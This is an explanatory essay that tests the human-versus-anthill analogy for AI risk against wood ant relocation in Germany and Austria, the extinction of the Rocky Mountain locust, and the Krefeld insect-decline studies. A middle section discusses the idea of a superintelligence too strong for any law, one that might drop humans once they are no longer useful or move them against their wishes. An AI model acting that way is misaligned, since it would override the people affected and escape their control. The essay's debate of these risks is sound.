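Foresters value wood ants mainly for eating insects that damage trees. Michael Unger, who relocates wood ant nests in the Austrian state of Burgenland, says in Kurier's *Der Ameisenflüsterer* (2026) that the ants from one mound eat up to 3 kilograms of bark beetles a year. The figure is plausible, though Unger is an enthusiast. According to Schweizerischer Nationalpark's *Focus Ameisen* (2023), an average wood ant nest in the Swiss National Park has 150,000 workers weighing 8 milligrams each, or 1.2 kilograms of ants. To reach 3 kilograms, they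 would have to eat two and a half times their own weight over a year, and some nests in Burgenland are far bigger. The figure doesn't show how many trees the ants save, since a beetle outbreak may produce many more beetles than they can eat.

### What the law forbids

Germany's species protection ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2005) lists 13 species of the genus *Formica* as specially protected, including the red wood ant, *Formica rufa*, and its close relative *Formica polyctena*. The list also includes the hornet and every native bee, but no other ants, so it doesn't cover the species that usually nest under patios.

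Federal law forbids people to take specially protected animals from the wild, kill them, or damage or destroy the places where they breed and rest, according to LUBW, the environment agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg. The law also forbids seriously disturbing strictly protected animals at sensitive times, such as breeding and overwintering, but this smaller group includes none of the 13 ants.

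Conservation authorities can grant an exemption to rescue a threatened colony. *Umsiedelung von Waldameisenvölkern*, a guide from the German ant protection society (Deutsche Ameisenschutzwarte), explains that only qualified people with such an exemption may move a nest.

State law in Burgenland similarly forbids destroying, damaging or removing the nests of mound-building wood ants, and deliberately catching, injuring or killing the ants. Switzerland also protects them, according to *Formica s. str*, a page on a website for ant keepers.

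This protection doesn't reflect a general fondness for ants. The German city of Ludwigsburg, for example, is using water, poison and parasites against *Tapinoma magnum*, an invasive ant whose huge colonies undermine whole neighborhoods (Walf 2026, *Wasser, Gift und Parasiten*).

### How to move an anthill

The first step in the ant protection society's guide is to survey the whole site on foot before construction begins. The survey includes grassy areas because one of the protected species also lives in meadows. The surveyors then mark every nest on the site and beside the access roads, where drivers may not see a mound under snow.

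The guide recommends moving nests between March, once the frosts are over, and mid-July. Moves up to the end of August are possible but often don't go well, and winter moves are impossible. The best time is early spring, when the whole colony gathers on the surface of the mound to warm up in the sun. The ants then stay in the dome until about mid-May. Just after the sunning is a good time to catch the queens, because they are also in the dome, laying their first eggs. Near houses, the deadline is mid-May, because ants that panic during a later move may take shelter indoors.

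Unger digs out the nest piece by piece with his bare hands and puts the nest material, ants and eggs into barrels. He smears the rims with paraffin oil, which the ants won't cross. The guide recommends gloves, because nests often contain broken glass.

A nest can extend two meters below ground. Unger says a nest in southern Burgenland can have up to 5 million workers and 1,000 to 5,000 queens. He tries to take them all, but missing a few queens probably doesn't matter when there are so many.

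The new site should be at least 300 meters away, or the ants may walk back. Open woodland is suitable unless it is on a north-facing slope, already has wood ants or carpenter ants, or is likely to be built on later. Unger rebuilds the nest there layer by layer, with the queens in the core, where the temperature is normally 25 to 30°C.

Relocated ants need food until they find their own. Wardens put sugar or bee-feeding paste in the nest as they rebuild it, and the guide also recommends a ring of sugar around it. Ants left at the old site start rebuilding immediately, so someone has to return every five to seven days to collect them. Unger leaves bee paste there as bait.

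Most of the direct cost is therefore skilled labor, including the return visits. Waiting may cost a developer more, because a nest that workers discover in late summer may have to stay in place until the following spring.

### Relocated colonies and population trends

Two out of ten relocated colonies leave their new site, according to the society's guide. The share that survive could be higher or lower than eight in ten, because a colony that leaves may do well elsewhere and one that stays may die during its first winter. The guide doesn't cite a study for the figure, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from people who do this work. To measure survival, researchers would have to revisit relocated nests for several years and compare them with unmoved nests.

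The society counted 4,800 relocated colonies in Germany between 1985 and 2010, or about 185 a year. Its list of reasons for relocation starts with house building, nuisance to residents and road construction, and also includes cycle paths, cemeteries and a stadium. Reservoirs are on the list too, so people moved some German colonies in the position of Hawking's anthill before the land was flooded.

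Walsroder Zeitung's *100 Ameisen-Umzüge sind geschafft* (2026) reports that Holger Schade and Walter Heidelberg, wardens in one district of Lower Saxony, had only a few jobs in 2021, their first year, but have now completed 100 ant relocations. This could mean that the area has more wood ants, more construction, or more people who know whom to call.

It is unclear whether wood ants are increasing or declining under protection. In 1951, before the current law, the zoologist Karl Gößwald wrote that ants had declined generally over the previous 25 years, the rarer species most. Monitoring is patchy even in protected areas. In Germany's Hunsrück-Hochwald National Park, visitors could often see wood ant nests, but until a recent survey nobody knew which species had built them.

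There is a better estimate for the Swiss National Park, though only for 1988, when a count found more than three nests per hectare. That density would mean over 15,000 nests in the park's forests. Researchers counted along strips beside marked trails, where more sunlight may reach the ground, so the forest interior may have had fewer nests per hectare. Even if the true total was half of 15,000, the park had more wood ant colonies than German wardens relocated in 26 years. Although relocation matters a great deal to the colonies involved, the fate of a species probably depends much more on what happens to its forests.

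### Tesla's factory and a motorway

Elon Musk's company Tesla had to plan for the ants at its factory site in Grünheide, near Berlin, although his version of the analogy ends with "goodbye anthill". Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest there in February 2020. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) described a race to find new homes for the wildlife. Tesla's published list of measures included resettling the ants, moving lizards and putting up 400 birdhouses, according to Clean Energy Wire.

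These reports describe plans but don't include the number of nests or how the colonies fared afterward. Wardens can't move wood ants in winter, so any nests still in the felling area would have had to stay among the stumps until spring, with machines working around them. The Grünheide case therefore shows that a large company had to plan for ants, but not whether it saved them.

A road project in southern Germany is closer to Musk's example. SWP's *A8-Ausbau bei Elchingen* (2026) reports that ten wood ant colonies had to be moved out of a forest near Ulm before work to widen the A8 motorway began in the autumn.

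### The anthill in Lichterfelde Süd

The best-documented dispute is over a former US Army training ground on the southern edge of Berlin, where the developer Groth Group planned 2,500 apartments. Groth had already relocated 993 sand lizards when someone found a nest of *Formica polyctena* under brambles and hop vines in July 2025.

Groth applied to move the nest, and the district refused because it was too late in the year. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* gives the permitted period as mid-March to mid-May, which is stricter than the ant protection society's guide. BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) reports that the district agreed to terms for working around the nest in the meantime, but Groth warned of delays. Urban Aykal, the Green politician responsible for conservation in the district, doubted that construction would start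 in spring 2026 even without the ants.

By March 2026 Groth was selling most of the project. Schmeichel (2026), in *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen*, blamed the nest and complained that ants now mattered more than people. Two members of Berlin's parliament then asked the city government, the Senate, whether an anthill had obstructed the project. The Senate replied that a single anthill was no obstacle to the project as a whole, that Groth and the district had dealt with the additional nest together, and that work was on schedule under the contract. It didn't know why Groth had largely withdrawn (Brychcy and Zillich, 2026, *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*).

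Both sides had an interest in their version. Schmeichel, who publishes a business magazine, was campaigning for faster construction, and the Senate wanted to show that it was getting homes built. The dates support the Senate's version. Groth bought the land in 2012, and construction was supposed to start around 2020, five years before anyone found the nest. The ants may have been the final setback, but they can't have caused most of the delay.

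Schmeichel has a stronger case about protected species in general. According to city figures he cites, they affect 17 housing projects with about 12,300 homes, and 11 of those projects already face delays. But most of the animals he mentions in these disputes are not ants. They include larks, toads, lizards and a rare beetle.

The Berlin project is going ahead under new owners. WÖHR + BAUER's *Start der Ausschreibung zur Erschließung* (2026) announced in June that the developers were seeking contractors for the roads and utilities. The developers now plan about 2,700 homes, slightly more than before the ants were found, and hope to finish by 2035.

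### Whether care decides the outcome

The wood ant cases weaken the claim that a stronger party will destroy a weaker one in its way. The builder usually gets the land, but the colony has a chance to live elsewhere. Relocating a colony takes much more effort than stepping over ants on a sidewalk, the kind of consideration Harris mentions.

The law can protect ants from a builder who doesn't care about them if other people do care and have power over the builder. Groth had to ask the district for permission because the German state is stronger than a property company. A superintelligence might be stronger than any government, in which case nobody could enforce laws against it. People would then be safe only if the superintelligence cared about them or other AIs of similar strength protected them.

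Some critics of the analogy think it could, because people will build the AI, while ants did not design human brains. One commenter in an online discussion of AI risk imagined that ants had made people find them as lovable as puppies and feel a pain as sharp as touching a hot stove whenever they hurt one. People would then kill ants only when they really had to. The person who started the discussion replied that the gap in ability would be so extreme that it hardly mattered who had designed whom.

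This reply confuses the designer's intelligence with the goals of the thing designed. If the people in the commenter's example loved ants, becoming smarter wouldn't by itself give them a reason to stop. They would have a reason to avoid such a change, since they would expect their future selves to hurt something they love. But the example assumes that the ants got the design right.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that assumption is the weak point. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car replaced them, and that the remaining horses are here because some people like having them around. He agrees that an AI that cared about people in this way wouldn't kill them, but says nobody knows how to make one care. He also thinks getting it to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem.

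Wood ants have so far had support both because Unger loves them and because forest owners want their beetles eaten. The second reason would disappear if someone invented a cheaper way to control bark beetles, as it did for most working horses when machines replaced them. Humans who were useful to a superintelligence could lose its support in the same way if it could build something that did their job better.

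### What the ants would want

An agent that cares about a weaker party may still not do what that party wants. Computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants. He uses "alignment" to mean doing what the ants would want by their own concepts, rather than taking good care of them as humans understand it.

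In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because ants couldn't conceive of that task, and the colonies collapse when an infection arrives. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the nests.

To prevent such perverse results, later versions limit what the humans may do. In the fifth memoir, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants, but they may only take actions that ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

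The last two memoirs give the humans far more freedom. In one, they spread through the galaxy to keep the Earth's ants safe, but can't take any ants with them because the anthill is sacred. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to fly some ants at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

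Relocating a wood ant nest is good care by human standards. The warden decides what the colony needs, and much of what the ants do works against the plan. Ants left behind start rebuilding on the site due to be excavated, and a colony that isn't moved far enough may return to it. If the warden treated this behavior as the ants' decision and left them there, the excavation would kill them.

A superintelligence that treated people as Unger treats ants might keep them safe and well fed in a place they hadn't chosen. Humanity would survive, so the extinction claim would be wrong, but many people would still consider this a disaster.

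People have a large advantage over ants because they can say in advance that they don't want to be moved. Conitzer sees no good reason to expect that AI will surpass people by so little that they could still, with effort and help, follow its reasoning and usefully weigh in on decisions. If he is right, people could still object to a plan they understood, such as an eviction, but they would be in the ants' position when the AI had options that no human could have thought of.

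## The extinction of the Rocky Mountain locust

Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust covered much of the American West in the 1870s, and within about 30 years the species was extinct. Settlers had taken over the river valleys where it bred, and nobody tried to relocate it. This is the strongest insect case for the analogy's third claim, because a whole species died out and not just the colonies on one building site. According to *A little history on the Rocky Mountain locust* (Feidt, 2002), the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood considers the locust the only pest species that people have driven to extinction.

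### Measuring a swarm by telegraph

The most famous swarm passed over eastern Nebraska in June 1875. Albert Child, a doctor interested in the weather, telegraphed east and west to find out how wide it was. His letter is in the U.S. Entomological Commission's *Second Report of the United States Entomological Commission* (1880), the work of three scientists whom Congress had paid to study the locust. He found an unbroken front of 110 miles, then a patchier stretch of another 40. Locusts were visible overhead for six or seven hours a day on five days in a row. The wind averaged about 10 miles per hour, and Child thought the locusts were doing at least 15. Assuming that they never stopped, he worked out the size of the swarm:

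120 hours × 15 miles per hour = 1,800 miles long

1,800 miles × 110 miles = 198,000 square miles

That area is slightly smaller than Colorado and Wyoming combined, as Mental Floss' *The Locust that Ate the American West* points out. Child called his own result "utterly incredible" but saw no way to dismiss it.

The weakest assumption is that the locusts flew all night, though Child had some evidence for it. One July evening he watched a swarm until after seven, and the next morning he found no locusts on the ground but saw them overhead again at 8:30, when it is usually still too cool for them to take off. His estimate of their speed is also doubtful. D. F. Weymouth, an observer in Minnesota, watched high-flying locusts through a strong glass and saw them keep pace with drifting cottonwood seeds, so they were probably moving no faster than the wind. If the 1875 swarm traveled at 10 miles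 per hour, and only during the 30 to 35 hours when Child could see it, it covered 33,000 to 38,500 square miles, less than a fifth of his figure.

Child didn't count the locusts. Mental Floss puts the swarm at 3.5 trillion, and Recently Extinct Species' *Melanoplus spretus Walsh, 1866* puts the whole species at 12.5 trillion. Spread over Child's full area, the lower number is about two locusts per three square feet, and the higher one is more than two per square foot. At the lower density, the smallest area would hold roughly 600 billion locusts.

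The locust was extremely abundant, although estimates of its numbers are very uncertain. Earth's 20 quadrillion ants belong to about 14,000 described species, an average of 1.4 trillion ants per species. If either published number for the locust is about right, it outnumbered the average ant species. A Times Higher Education review of Lockwood's book on the locust gives a peak of about 15 trillion locusts, weighing 8.5 million tons, compared with 11 million tons of bison.

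*First Annual Report of the United States Entomological Commission* (1878) estimated farmers' losses to the locusts from 1874 to 1877 at $200 million, but noted that reliable data were hard to get. The damage in 1874 alone was about $50 million, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado farmers battled biblical grasshopper plagues in 1876*. The locusts also ate fence posts and the laundry on the line. In Utah in 1879, they lay so thickly on the rails that a train crew had to split the train in two to get it up a hill.

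The swarms then stopped, and Mississippi Entomological Museum's *Rocky Mountain Locust* (2021) dates the last living specimen to 1902. The entomologist Morgan Hebard reported three later specimens, from Colorado in 1904. The IUCN listed the species as extinct in 2014.

### Where the locust lived between outbreaks

Locusts are grasshoppers that can develop in two ways. When they are sparse, they live as ordinary solitary grasshoppers, but when they are crowded and conditions are right, they become gregarious and swarm. People noticed the Rocky Mountain locust when it swarmed, but according to Extinct & Endangered, the website of a museum exhibition, it probably died out during a solitary phase.

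The Entomological Commission divided the locust's range into regions. In the Permanent region, covering the northern Rockies and the neighboring plains, the locust could survive indefinitely. In the Temporary region further east, swarms could arrive, eat the crops and lay eggs, but their descendants grew weaker and died out unless they flew back. In a strip between the two, the locust could survive for several years. Riley, one of the commissioners, had already published a map in 1877 separating the permanent breeding region from the places the locust only visited.

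The Permanent region covered nearly 400,000 square miles according to one chapter of the 1880 report, and at least 500,000 according to another. But the locusts laid their eggs on only a small part of it. The commissioners thought the egg-laying areas probably never totaled more than 25,000 or 30,000 square miles, except in the biggest outbreak years. They placed the breeding grounds in the richer valleys and plateaus and in strips along streams.

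A nineteenth-century encyclopedia article, reproduced as Chest of Books' *Rocky Mountain Locust*, says the insect bred mainly on "vast hot and dry plains and plateaus". The commissioners, however, called a desert origin a popular error, since the locust did badly on sand, cactus and sagebrush. The article partly supports the commissioners, because it also reports immense numbers hatching along the Yellowstone River and in the valleys of the three forks of the Missouri.

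Between outbreaks the locust seems to have retreated even further. Modern estimates of its permanent breeding grounds range from 3 to 3,000 square miles, so nobody knows how small the area was, but even the largest estimate is less than 1% of the Permanent region. A place where a species survives after disappearing from the rest of its range is called a refuge.

### How farmers could destroy a refuge

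Lockwood and Larry DeBrey proposed in 1990 that settlers destroyed the locust by farming these valleys. The locusts laid their eggs in the soil near streams. Farmers plowed that soil and flooded it to irrigate their crops, while cattle trampled the banks. Farmers also replaced wild plants with crops such as alfalfa, on which young grasshoppers of several species grow poorly. The locusts that did hatch couldn't leave for about seven weeks, until they had working wings.

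A farmer who plowed in the right place could destroy a very large number of locust eggs. A correspondent in Saline County, Nebraska, told the Entomological Commission that the locusts had laid up to 300 eggs per square inch in many places. An acre at that density would hold about 1.9 billion, though few acres anywhere can have been so full, and Nebraska wasn't part of the refuge.

Farmers were already settling the valleys. The Gallatin Valley in Montana, a basin about 32 miles long and 23 miles wide on one of the three forks of the Missouri, had 1,578 residents in 1870. Ten years later the commissioners wrote that ranches had taken up much of the land along its streams. They also noticed that only a small part of the dry country further east could ever be farmed, and that the locusts bred "only, or at least chiefly, in these restricted areas". Farmers and locusts ended up in the same places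 because both needed water and decent soil.

This would explain how such an abundant insect could disappear so fast. Suppose the locusts lost every refuge in 1875, and each generation on the prairie was a tenth the size of the one before. The rate is invented, but the species had only one generation a year. Starting from 12.5 trillion, fewer than one locust would be left after 14 years. A starting population a thousand times larger would have lasted only three years longer.

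The locust's numbers therefore didn't protect it, because nearly all of them were in places where the species couldn't persist. What mattered was the small share of its range that held all the survivors between outbreaks. A species with the same population spread over many places where it could breed permanently would have been much harder to wipe out. (The comparison with humanity depends on whether people would have a refuge that an AI didn't want.)

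A small refuge can still hold many locusts. At one locust per square foot, three square miles would hold about 84 million. By most standards a population that large is safe, but not if all of it lives on good farmland.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The locust's decline coincided with the settlement of the valleys, and farming kills locust eggs, but nobody was counting the locusts there as they disappeared. The John Locke Foundation quotes an article in the Bozeman Magpie saying that the theory seems "vaguely unsatisfactory" to many people who study insects, partly because the collapse came before synthetic insecticides and modern farming.

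I don't think the lack of insecticides matters much, since a plow can destroy eggs without them. A better objection is that farmers would have had to ruin every refuge. The commissioners thought the locust also bred permanently on the Canadian plains, and they described unfarmed grassy valleys inside Yellowstone National Park. The locust may never have bred in the park, much of which is high and cold. The Canadian breeding grounds are harder to explain. Either settlers disrupted those too, or the locusts there couldn't last without new arrivals from the south. Small leftover populations could also have died out in a few bad years, even with no farming nearby.

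### Climate, bison and fire

Weather is unlikely to have caused the extinction alone. Drought made outbreaks more likely, so a run of wet or cold years could have reduced the locust's numbers. But archaeologists have found a cache of Rocky Mountain locusts in Nevada that is about 14,100 years old, so the species had survived the end of the last ice age, a much bigger change in climate than any in the late nineteenth century. The next drought cycle after the 1870s also brought no invasion. Weather might still have killed off a population that farming had already reduced.

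The loss of the bison is harder to rule out. Hunters nearly exterminated them in the same decades, and bison grazing may have maintained the grassland that the locust needed. The timing fits about as well as it does for farming. However, most bison lived on the open plains, where the locust could spread but mostly could not persist. Their loss could explain the extinction only if bison also kept the valleys suitable for locusts and the cattle that replaced them did not.

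Changes in fire are a third possibility, because settlers altered how often the prairie burned. Fire doesn't seem to have controlled locust numbers directly. The Entomological Commission concluded in its first report that prairie fires did not influence the locust's increase, though it left open an indirect connection in the past. In its second report, the Commission explained that burning grass doesn't kill eggs in the ground, and that many young locusts gather on bare patches that the flames miss. In northwestern Iowa the authorities saved the old grass over the winter and burned it after the locusts hatched, but "undiminished hordes" still ravaged the wheat.

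The commissioners disagreed about burning. Another chapter of the second report defends it, and its author had seen fire kill enormous numbers of locusts. If even well-timed fires had mixed results, a change in the number of accidental fires probably didn't cause the extinction. Less fire could still have changed which plants grew in the valleys, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effects of plows and cattle.

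### Did the locust really die out?

The most serious challenge is that the locust may not be extinct. *Melanoplus sanguinipes*, a grasshopper still common in North America, looks similar and sometimes migrates. If the Rocky Mountain locust was only the swarming phase of this or another living species, then people stopped the swarming without eliminating a species, and the case would no longer support the extinction claim.

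Lockwood compared the body measurements of the two in 1989 and treated them as separate species. Theodore Cohn criticized that paper in a 1994 article about using male genitalia to classify grasshoppers, and Lockwood replied in 1996 with *Phallic Facts, Fallacies, and Fantasies*.

Researchers found more specimens in glaciers, where locusts that had landed on the ice were still frozen. In *Preserved insect fauna of glaciers of Fremont County in Wyoming*, Lockwood, Debrey and colleagues (1994) report on searches from 1989 to 1992. On Knife Point Glacier they found the first intact grasshoppers recovered from ice in 40 years. Serlin (2007) describes the locust's path "from terrestrial terror to frozen artifact" in the introduction to an interview with Lockwood.

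In 2004 Chapco and Litzenberger compared DNA from eight museum specimens of the locust and from fragments found in glaciers with DNA from other North American *Melanoplus* species. They used mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers. The glacier sequences matched the museum sequences, so the frozen insects were Rocky Mountain locusts. The locust's closest relative appeared to be *Melanoplus bruneri* rather than *M. sanguinipes*, which others had suggested.

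This counts against the idea that the locust was a phase of *sanguinipes*, but it isn't conclusive. Several species in the group didn't form separate branches on the family tree. Recently split species can still share old gene variants from their common ancestor, and four stretches of mitochondrial DNA may be too little to tell them apart. Sequencing much more of the genome could resolve this. The absence of swarms for over a century is a good reason to think the locust is extinct, although it can't rule out a surviving solitary form that nobody recognizes.

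The DNA also varied too much for the species to have passed through a genetic bottleneck, a period when so few animals breed that most genetic variety is lost. The locust therefore wasn't dwindling to a few survivors long before the settlers came. But the specimens date from the years of the great swarms, so they can't show what happened in the final decade.

### Whether people meant to do it

People wanted to get rid of the locust. The Entomological Commission described machines that crushed locusts, sucked them up or knocked them into pans of coal oil. Missouri, Kansas, Minnesota and Nebraska passed locust laws. Nebraska required everyone aged 16 to 60 to spend at least two days killing locusts at hatching time or pay a $10 fine, and Missouri paid a dollar a bushel for locusts collected in March. The commissioners also helped to import two dozen English rooks to eat locusts in Colorado,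 but only one bird survived.

Most of this effort probably had little effect on the species, because it took place largely in the Temporary region, where the locusts would have died out or flown away anyway. Killing the young there reduced the number that could return to the breeding grounds, and farmers saved some crops. But the same methods had failed to stop the swarms, and the commissioners saw "no prospect at present" of exterminating the locust by artificial means.

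The Entomological Commission recommended settling the valleys as a way to control the locust, so their settlement was less accidental than it may seem. The commission suggested giving a strip of public land 50 or 60 miles wide, from the Black Hills to the Canadian border, to a company that would build a railroad and irrigate the land. Farmers could then destroy eggs and young in the middle of the breeding grounds. The commissioners reasoned that killing thousands there would do as much good as killing millions in a migrating swarm. One of them, A. S. Packard, predicted that the locust might be exterminated in many places within 10 or 20 years.

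Most of the plowing and irrigation would have happened without the locust, because people wanted the land for crops and cattle. The commissioners themselves expected farmers to move in near any good mine to sell food to the miners. A Montana farmer who plowed up locust eggs may have been pleased about it, and may even have plowed some fields for that reason. If Lockwood and DeBrey are right, the extinction was mostly incidental harm, with some deliberate killing that probably sped it up.

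Fire ants, by contrast, survived a long campaign to eradicate them. The settlers had no comparable plan for the locust, and the experts who most wanted to control it thought extermination was impossible. These experts were trying to keep it from migrating and expected it to remain an ordinary farm pest, like the potato beetle.

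## The Krefeld study and the dispute over insect decline

Flying insects in western Germany are much better documented than the Rocky Mountain locust, which nobody counted as it disappeared. The entomological society of Krefeld began trapping and weighing them in a standardized way in 1989. In *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass*, Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017) used the society's catches from 63 sites to estimate that flying insect biomass fell by 76% between 1989 and 2016, and by 82% in midsummer.

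All 63 sites in the Krefeld study were in protected areas. In Hawking's analogy, the ants die because somebody wants the ground under their nest. If the study is right, insects can also become far scarcer on land set aside for nature.

### What the traps measured

A Malaise trap looks like a small tent with open sides. Insects fly into a net across the middle, climb toward the highest corner and drop into a bottle of alcohol. The society ran its traps day and night from spring to early autumn and emptied them every 11 days on average. Every trap had the same design and faced the same way, so catches from different years would be comparable.

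The 1,503 catches weighed 53.5 kilograms in total. To weigh each one, the entomologists tipped it into a sieve, waited until the alcohol dripped only once every ten seconds, and put the wet insects on a scale. Repeated weighings of the same sample differed from their average by about 0.4%, so weighing errors can't explain a decline of three quarters.

Biomass is quick to measure, but the same fall could mean that every species lost three quarters of its members, or that a few heavy, common species almost vanished while many small ones did not decline. As with pitfall traps, the catch also depends on how active the insects are. Their activity can vary with the day's temperature and rain, according to *Temperature and water availability drive insect seasonality*, a study of Sweden and Madagascar.

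Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature* describes the 2017 result as showing that "we have lost three-quarters of our flying insects". This is too broad, because 57 of the 63 sites were in one German state, North Rhine-Westphalia, and farmland surrounded almost all the sites.

### Comparing different reserves in different years

The society trapped insects in only one year at 37 of the sites, in two years at 20, and in three or four years at six. It avoided returning more often because the traps kill the insects that a reserve is supposed to protect. So most comparisons between earlier and later years are between different reserves.

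Suppose a trap in one reserve caught 10 grams a day in 1990 and a trap in another caught 2 grams a day in 2015. Insects may have declined, or the second reserve may always have had fewer. Across dozens of reserves, these differences should average out, unless the society started with the richest ones. Hallmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one yearly trend for all the sites. It allowed for the season, the type of habitat, and each site being somewhat richer or poorer than average.

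The trend was a fall of 6.1% a year, which leaves this share after 27 years:

0.939²⁷ ≈ 0.18

Insect catches fell by 82% in midsummer but by less at the beginning and end of the season, so the decline over the whole season was smaller.

To check whether the choice of sites had produced the trend, Hallmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 26 sites where the society had trapped in more than one year, and again found a decline of 76%. This is good evidence that the trend didn't arise just because the society trapped in poorer reserves in later years.

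The decline at sites with repeat visits is weaker evidence against the possibility that a few bad years explain the result. Of the society's 33 return visits, 26 were in 2014 or 2016. If those two years were poor for insects across the region, the sites with repeat visits would show a decline too. The basic model has a term for good and bad sites but none for good and bad years, so its margin of error, about two percentage points either way, is probably too narrow.

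The only comparable long-term study of flying insect biomass at the time was British, and it found much less change. It used suction traps 12.2 meters tall at four sites from 1973 to 2002, and biomass fell at only one site. But those traps mainly catch high-flying insects, while the Krefeld traps catch insects within about a meter of the ground, so both results could be right.

### Was it the weather?

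Hallmann and colleagues found that weather, the plants around the traps and land use within 200 meters did not account for the decline. The average temperature had risen by half a degree and catches were bigger in warm weather, so warming should have increased the biomass. In their final model, the changes they had measured would together have left biomass stable or raised it by about 8%. They suspected more intensive farming, but had no data on pesticides or fertilizer to test this.

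Six years later, a second team, Müller, Hothorn and colleagues, reanalyzed the same catches with more detailed weather data in *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (2023). They included the weather during each catch and unusual weather earlier in the insects' life cycle, when they might still have been eggs or larvae. Unusual warmth can affect insects differently from ordinary warmth. The review *Insect Decline—Evaluation of Potential Drivers of a Complex Phenomenon* cites research in which flying insect biomass dropped in summer months that were hotter than the long-term average.

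Once their model included these weather variables, the year no longer made a significant difference. Weather alone accounted for the decline and for an increase in newer catches, which ran to 2022. Müller and colleagues still saw cause for concern, because continuing climate change could bring more bad combinations of weather. The University of Würzburg, where Müller works, said in a news release that protecting insects was even more urgent than people had thought.

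This explanation could fit the Krefeld catches by chance. The catches come from only 25 different years, and with so many months and kinds of weather to choose from, some combination is likely to match a downward trend. The best test is to predict catches that weren't used to build the model, as Müller's team did with the newer ones. But the test is fair only if the newer traps stood in similar places.

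Hallmann's team argued in *Nature* in March 2025 that insects hadn't recovered. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline*, some of the newer samples came from artificially created niches in forests, which naturally have more insects than other habitats. The team also rejected the statistical models and reported new data that showed no recovery. Hans de Kroon, a member of the team, said in Radboud University's announcement that the weather paper "takes giant leaps to unwarranted inferences" and diverts attention from threats such as pesticides and habitat loss. The publication list in the University of Würzburg's *Julia Freund* shows that Müller's team replied on the pages directly after the criticism, so the two teams haven't settled the matter.

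More recent catches are evidence against a recovery. Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, used the Krefeld society's traps and weighing method in 21 reserves across Germany in 2020 and 2021. They set five traps in a line at each site, usually from a farm field into the reserve. The traps inside the reserves caught about as little as the Krefeld traps had between 2007 and 2016.

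These reserves all bordered farmland and were mostly different from the original ones, so they can't give a trend for any one place. Two of the authors also belong to the Krefeld society, so this is not a fully independent check. A single year's catch can also be very misleading. Between 2020 and 2021, biomass fell by 42% at one site and rose by 51% at another, where someone had sown a strip of wildflowers next to the reserve.

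The claim that insects have returned to the levels of 30 years ago therefore looks weak. It is harder to say how much of the original decline was due to weather. The two teams agree that catches had become much smaller by the 2010s, but they disagree about the cause and about whether better weather would be enough to reverse the decline.

### The "insect apocalypse"

The Krefeld study made insect decline famous. In November 2018 the *New York Times Magazine* put the subject on its cover with the headline "The Insect Apocalypse Is Here". According to Retraction Watch's *A prolific evolutionary biologist caught faking data decades ago*, the article described many drivers' impression that fewer insects were hitting their windshields.

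Six months later, the Danish biologist Anders Møller published numbers that seemed to confirm this. He reported that over 22 years and 1,375 drives through the countryside, the number of insects splattered on the car fell by 80% on one route and 97% on another. The journal retracted the paper in 2026 because of duplications and inconsistencies in the data. Manu Saunders, an ecologist who considers insect declines a genuine concern, welcomed the retraction and said that many studies in the field rely on cherry-picked evidence.

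The most widely repeated global claim, that 40% of insect species are threatened with extinction, comes from *Worldwide decline of the entomofauna*, a 2019 review by Francisco Sánchez-Bayo and Kris Wyckhuys. The review also suggested that insect biomass may be falling by 2.5% a year, according to The Scientist's *Insect study reveals mixed bag of population trends*.

Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys searched a database for studies that mentioned insects, surveys and words beginning with "declin". This is a serious flaw because such a search can't show what share of species are declining. If 40 of 100 monitored populations fell, 30 rose and 30 stayed level, the search would mostly find the 40, and someone who read only those studies would conclude that nearly all insects are disappearing. The flaw doesn't cast doubt on the individual declines. Other critics objected that the studies covered too few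 regions and groups of insects to represent the whole world.

Even if biomass did fall by 2.5% a year, about 8% would be left after a century. That would be a catastrophe for birds and for plants that need pollinators, but not the end of insects that "apocalypse" suggests.

### Combining surveys from many places

A better way to estimate a general trend is to collect long-running surveys whether or not they found a decline. Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances*, combined 166 surveys of 1,676 sites in 41 countries, each covering at least ten years. Insects on land declined by about 9% per decade, or 22% over 27 years, compared with 76% over 27 years in the Krefeld study, which was one of the 166. Freshwater insects increased by about 11% per decade.

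The increase in freshwater insects doesn't make up for the decrease in insects on land, because fresh water covers only 2.4% of the land surface. Both average trends also depended on which data were included. Without the North American data, the decline on land shrank from 0.92% a year to 0.49%. Without 14 outlying datasets, it was 0.66%, and the freshwater increase fell by more than two thirds, to 0.34% a year. Protected areas contained 34% of the sites but cover only 15% of the world's land, so the most intensively used land was underrepresented.

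Marion Desquilbet, Laurence Gaume and colleagues (2020) soon criticized the synthesis. They went through all 166 of its studies and found problems with how it had handled 113 of them. In one dataset, 81 missing values were coded as "101", and the synthesis treated each as a count of 101 insects. In 57 studies, researchers had changed the conditions experimentally or compared sites after an event such as a wildfire. A single Swedish dataset supplied 43% of the freshwater sites.

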